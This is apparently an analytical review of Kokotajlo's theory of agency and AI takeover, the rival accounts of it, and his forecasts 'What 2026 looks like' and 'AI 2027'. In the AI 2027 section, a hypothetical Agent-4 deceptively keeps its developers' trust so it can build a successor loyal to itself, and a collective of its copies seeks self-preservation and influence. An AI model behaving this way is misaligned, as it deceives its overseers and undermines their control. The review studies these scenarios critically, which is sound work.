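In his argument about takeover, Kokotajlo assumes that the agents want power and considers whether they could get it. He imagines a purple fire called Magefyre, which burns a little hotter than ordinary fire, throws its sparks a little farther and catches on more kinds of fuel. A city is already burning when a wizard starts a small Magefyre in one corner. Kokotajlo expects the Magefyre to end up burning more of the city than the ordinary fire, unless the city burns down before the Magefyre has grown, or ordinary fire surrounds the Magefyre and uses up the fuel nearby.

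He thinks agents similarly differ in how quickly and reliably they gather resources and use them to gather more. He argues that small differences in this ability lead to large differences in the outcome, and that in the long run "the most powerful agent will win." He adds that the long run will feel surprisingly short, as it did when the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus displaced Delta.

How short it is depends heavily on the size of the advantage. Kokotajlo gives no growth rates, so the calculation here isn't his. Suppose that an incumbent starts *R* times as large as its rival, that both grow at steady rates, and that the rival's doubling time is a fraction *f* of the incumbent's. While the incumbent doubles *n* times, the rival doubles *n*/*f* times. To catch up, it needs log₂ *R* extra doublings, which gives

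*n* = log₂ *R* × *f* / (1 − *f*).

For a rival that starts 1,000 times smaller, log₂ *R* is about 10. If the incumbent doubles every year, a rival with a 10% shorter doubling time (*f* = 0.9) catches up in about 90 years, and one with half the incumbent's doubling time (*f* = 0.5) catches up in about 10.

Ninety doublings multiply the incumbent's size by about 10²⁷. A fire that began with one gram of wood would have to consume about a sixth of the mass of the Earth. With a 10% advantage, the first of Kokotajlo's exceptions therefore becomes the normal result, because the city burns down long before the Magefyre catches up. Ten doublings multiply the incumbent's size by only about 1,000, which is much more plausible for a company or an army. Omicron had a large advantage, since its cases were doubling every few days in places where Delta was hardly growing.

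The rival would need less time if its advantage widened as it grew. Kokotajlo's theory gives some reason to expect this, because agents use what they gain to get better at gaining more. But people, unlike a fire, can notice that they are losing and respond by copying a rival's methods, refusing to trade with it or cutting off its electricity. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report expected a misaligned system to appear among many other advanced systems, where people could probably keep it in check, much as states now restrain one another.

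In a more concrete example, Kokotajlo says the first mildly superhuman agent might use 100 times as much computing power as a human brain, need 100 times as much experience to learn anything, and be unable to process images or control a body. But the laboratory that built it can run 100,000 copies, which share what they learn. He expects the copies to become better than their human opponents at reasoning, strategy and persuasion, then use these skills to defeat them and gather more computers and human helpers.

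His figures imply that the copies together learn as much as 1,000 people (100,000 divided by 100). At that rate, they would gain a person's year of experience in about nine hours and the experience of a forty-year career in about two weeks. Unlike 1,000 separate people, every copy would then have all of that experience. To run the copies, the laboratory would need as much computing power as 10 million human brains.

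This calculation assumes that each copy gathers experience as fast as a person does, that no two copies learn the same thing, and that sharing loses nothing. Without sharing, each copy would need a century to learn what a person learns in a year. If 99% of the copies' experience were redundant or lost in sharing, the group would learn only as fast as 10 people.

Some experience also takes a fixed amount of time, however many copies there are. A copy practising persuasion needs somebody to talk to, and a strategy that takes a year to work takes a year to test. So the fortnight is realistic for subjects the copies can practise inside a computer, such as programming, but much less realistic for politics.

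Even if the copies learn this fast, they start out on the laboratory's machines, and its staff can switch them off. Kokotajlo covers the step from know-how to control of the world in a single clause. The example is also awkward for his claim about hybrids, because people using tools would be ahead of an agent that can't process images or control a body in any competition that depends on those abilities.

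Kokotajlo thought he was on the right track, and said that writing the posts had helped him understand what Yudkowsky and others had written about agency. But he called the theory "a beta version at best", and acknowledged that after many pages of analogies and intuitions he had "nothing like a proof or decisive empirical study".

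## After June 2022: replies, rival accounts and the forecasts

The six posts drew modest attention. In November 2025, their scores on LessWrong, which come from readers' votes, ranged from 18 for *Agents as P₂B Chain Reactions* to 44 for *P₂B*. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), scored 697 on the same site. The maxim still appears occasionally, as in *Slack in Cells, Slack in Brains*.

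### Two other explanations of agents

The two posts that Kokotajlo named when he gave the series a lower priority support some of his conclusions, but they explain agents differently.

The LessWrong user Veedrac wrote *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a story about an engineer who has built a very good text predictor. She has sound reasons to think it harmless, because it has no wants, keeps no memory between runs and can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. When she asks how to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, it names two online shops. When she asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would prompt the model for ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run the code. The program is a crude agent, although the model had no desire to become one. Training had made the model good at finding answers that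 work, and an agent is an effective way to get paperclips.

Veedrac therefore locates the danger in the quality of the model's answers, and treats agents as the most convenient way to act on them. If the engineer forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling a different model. Even if she takes only its advice on running a factory, excellent advice could lead her to a technology that kills everyone. In Kokotajlo's theory, by contrast, the power comes from the loop that gathers resources. Veedrac's story also describes how agency could arise as a byproduct without training putting a planner inside the model. But in the main version, the engineer reads the program and decides not to run it, and nothing happens. Veedrac acknowledges that an intelligent agent would have tried to make that decision harder for her.

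*Agency and Coherence* (2022) opens with a quotation from Yudkowsky about how small, consistent steps of reasoning can add up to a consistent whole. It then describes imaginary creatures that copy themselves and respond to each situation with a random reflex. Some go in circles because one reflex undoes the work of another. Those whose reflexes all push the same way get further, and they multiply if the place they reach helps them reproduce. Once such consistent creatures exist, they can live off the others. Yudkowsky's example of inconsistency is someone who trades five apples for an item, the item for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples. He loses an apple every time, and a consistent trading partner can keep it. According to the post, the pressure toward consistency is weaker in machine learning because most systems train alone.

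Kokotajlo commented that the argument fitted his theory nicely, because we should expect chain reactions of knowledge, resources and influence to win competitions for those same things. As he worded it, the claim is close to true by definition. But the post explains why selection might produce creatures that behave as if they had a goal, which his theory did not, since he started with a planner that already had one.

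Another commenter pointed out that consistency can slow an agent down. Suppose a consistent agent takes one unit of time per step, while a careless one takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. The careless agent's chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which stays above one half up to *n* = 68, so it will usually finish first in tasks of that length or shorter. Selection therefore favours consistency mainly in long tasks, or where somebody is waiting to exploit mistakes.

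### Is cooperation more powerful than agency?

In October 2022, a critic whose draft Kokotajlo had commented on questioned whether agency was the property that mattered. The critic measured power by biomass, the amount of living matter a species controls. Bacteria, plants and fungi, which don't plan, make up more than 99% of it. Among larger and faster-moving creatures, the critic singled out as exceptional humans, who make up about half the biomass of large animals, and ants and termites, which make up most of the biomass of insects but only 2% of insect species. Ants can't plan, but like termites and humans they cooperate in enormous numbers. The critic concluded that if cooperation brings more success than the pursuit of power, the usual argument for expecting power-seeking AI may fail.

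One reader replied that cooperators are nearly always part of something larger that competes with outsiders. Cells cooperate within an animal, and ants within a colony that fights its neighbours. The critic answered with symbiosis, in which different species help each other. Symbiosis is a fair counterexample, but the reader's point still weakens the case for optimism, because AI systems that cooperated perfectly with one another could be very dangerous to people outside the group.

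An ant colony also fits Kokotajlo's revised definition of an agent well, because it is a self-sustaining process that turns food into more ants and more food. The biomass evidence therefore counts against his claim that the biggest feedback loops tend to have planners in the middle, but not against the loops themselves. The human case can't settle the matter, because humans both plan and cooperate more than other large animals do.

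The critic suggested that planners might be scarce because agents are like bicycles, which are very efficient but which evolution could never reach by small improvements. If so, ordinary machine learning, which also proceeds by small improvements, wouldn't produce agents as a byproduct either, though engineers could still build them deliberately.

The critic's evidence from AI has held up less well. In 2022, the most promising systems were language models, which learn from what people have written, while systems that learned by trial and error seemed to have stalled. The critic acknowledged that this might be temporary. AI companies have since combined the two methods to make agents, much as Kokotajlo predicted in 2021.

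### The forecast of August 2021

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop where people wrote detailed histories of the future. He wrote a story for 2022, assumed it had come true, and continued one year at a time. The forecast came out two months before the first post in the series. He says he already held his ideas about agency by then, so they may have shaped the forecast, but he names other influences. He told Collier (2026), in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had extrapolated trends from work by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and asked what people could obviously do next with the technology they had.

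His answer was to combine many calls to a language model into what he called a bureaucracy. For example, if a shopper asked for a USB stick, one part of the system would search for one, compare prices and reviews, and buy it. Veedrac's paperclip program is a crude version of the same idea.

In the story, these systems disappoint for several years. The models of 2024 aren't very agentic, and their notes to themselves turn into gibberish. In 2025, companies begin training bureaucracies by trial and error, and AI learns to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, at the level of human experts. By 2026, the same methods have produced assistants that can do serious economic tasks.

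The companies in this story build agents on purpose because customers will pay for them, which matches the series' claim that agents would be useful. Agency as a byproduct plays almost no role. The closest example is a chatbot that stalls because its developers rewarded long conversations, and the developers change the reward when they notice the problem.

People also stay in charge throughout the published story. Kokotajlo later explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he stopped because he found takeover hard and confusing to write about. His median forecast for advanced AI at the time was about 2029. He said this because he thought many readers who expected advanced AI to take more than twenty years had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading.

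### *AI 2027*

The April 2025 forecast continues into the period he had left out. It is set mainly at OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models are named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe the AI systems of 2025 as functioning "more like employees", though unreliable ones. In their account of late 2026, people who can manage teams of AIs and check their work prosper.

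In *AI 2027*, the human role then shrinks over about nine months. In January 2027, every OpenBrain researcher in effect manages a team of AIs. In March, Agent-3 can write code better than any person, but the company keeps its engineers because they are better at deciding which experiments to run, a skill called research taste. By June, most of the staff can't usefully contribute, and some do harm by micromanaging. The best researchers still have good ideas, but often learn that the AIs tested them three weeks earlier. In September, each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and the staff can barely follow its work.

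This closely resembles Kokotajlo's claim that agents will beat people equipped with AI tools, and the micromanagers bring to mind his remark that a human team would keep up only if the person didn't interfere. But it fits the cautious version of the claim better than the bold one, because people still have something to add even when Agent-3 is far ahead of them at programming, as they did for some years in chess. Teams of people and AI lose only when the AI has also caught up in research taste.

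The scenario also quantifies the feedback loop, for which the series gave no growth rates. Agent-2 triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, and Agent-4 multiplies it by about 50. In August 2027, OpenBrain's Chinese rival is only two months behind, but its AIs multiply its research speed by 10 while the American AIs multiply OpenBrain's by 25, so the gap is likely to grow. Kokotajlo's weaker Magefyre would need a widening advantage like this to win quickly.

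However, the loop depends heavily on things other than thinking, because experiments need computing power and OpenBrain doesn't have enough. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. That is equivalent to 1.5 million programmers, yet algorithms improve only four times as fast. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call this fourfold estimate an "uncertain best guess". The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, which makes them equivalent to at least 15 million researchers, but algorithms improve only 50 times as fast.

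*AI 2027* also describes some of the steps between know-how and control of the world, which the series had skipped. Agent-4 keeps its developers' trust rather than trying to escape from its data centre, so they let it design its successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself. In P₂B's terms, it is making a better planner that shares its goal.

Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, since this happens all the time in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, much as Bostrom had expected of self-copying software. The collective also illustrates the reply about ants, because its members cooperate very well with each other but not with people outside it.

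### Where the agents' goals come from

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains its models to act as agents but doesn't control their goals. Early in training, a model has something more like reflexes, and it later picks up "drives" that help it do well. For example, a model that understands a task clearly is more likely to complete it, so training gives it a drive to seek clarity. This resembles Ngo's argument that machines may come to want useful things for their own sake, but it differs from the claim that agency arises as a byproduct, because the developers wanted an agent from the start.

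Nor does Kokotajlo assume that the drives will be for power. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, sets out six broad possibilities. An AI might adopt:

- the goals in its developers' written instructions
- the goals its developers actually had in mind
- a distorted version of either
- the goal of scoring well in training
- goals that merely went along with high scores, which might include knowledge, power or resources
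- something else, perhaps absorbed from the text it learned from

He also considers mixtures of these, and calls himself and his colleagues "extremely uncertain". One of them, the forecaster Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that any exact goal would be unlikely, and recalled giving the particular outcome in their story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The series had mostly left this question aside by asking what agents could do if they wanted power.

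Despite these parallels, there is little documented evidence that the theory influenced the forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the scenario drew on trends, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. Kokotajlo credits a report by Cotra for the training set-up in his supplement on goals. Four other people worked on the scenario. It is reasonable to think he carried his views on agents from one project to the next, but the same ideas were also available from Branwen, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

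### How the forecasts have done

The broad outline of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had held up well when Collier went through it with him in 2026. He had predicted that by 2025 agents would use computers, browse the web, run for long periods and chat with their users, and that assistants would become useful in 2026. He had also expected companies to let models work for longer before answering, which they did. He said he had been somewhat lucky to get the years right.

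Kokotajlo wrongly predicted that language models would learn to act as agents by playing games, but companies mostly trained them on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. Training on games was expensive, because a model has to process so many images, and was unlikely to bring in much revenue. A strong Diplomacy program appeared three years earlier than he predicted, but it played as well as people only when they didn't know it was a machine. He also expected far more AI propaganda than he could find evidence of, and new chip factories to open sooner than they did.

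The successful forecasts support his view that people would want agents and find ways to build them. They offer less support for the theory behind that view, because Carlsmith also expected strong incentives to build agents, and Branwen had argued for years that agents would replace tools. A critic who accepted only that agents would sell well could have made the same forecast for 2026.

Progress has so far been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. The AI Futures Project found that the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 came true at about 65% of the forecast pace, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. If progress from April 2025 continued at 65% of the forecast pace, the scenario's events of September 2027 would happen around the end of 2028, or in the middle of 2028 at 75%. This calculation is crude because progress in the scenario speeds up as AIs take over the research,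 so a delay in automating research would delay everything after it.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that the 2027 in the title had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. In 2021 Kokotajlo's median was already about 2029, so his forecast has moved less than the titles suggest.

### The claims and the AI of late 2026

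Kokotajlo's claim that agents would be worth building has proved right. AI companies now build agents deliberately, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Carlsmith's doubt that such tasks would require planning systems looks much weaker for programming than it did in 2021.

This success is almost no evidence for or against the claim that agency arises as a byproduct. When a company rewards a model for completing long tasks on a computer, and the model learns to plan, the company has got what it was aiming for. To test the claim, researchers would need to train systems for some other purpose and see whether any became agents.

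It is also unclear whether these systems are agents in the series' sense. When a coding agent fixes a fault in a payment system, the developer, not the agent, earns the fee and uses it to buy more chips and train a better model. This loop runs through the company, and people still make many of the decisions in it. AlphaZero's developers likewise built the loop that improved it. This supports the idea that planning and resources reinforce each other, but it does not show that AI systems pursue resources on their own behalf.

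The contest between agents and people is harder to judge. AI research is an important test, because the later stages of *AI 2027* depend on automating it. If agents did most of the programming but people were still better at choosing experiments, as in the scenario's spring of 2027, Kokotajlo could say that these weren't yet the human-level agents his claim was about. That would be consistent with what he wrote in 2021, but then his claim couldn't fail this test until agents matched people at choosing experiments.
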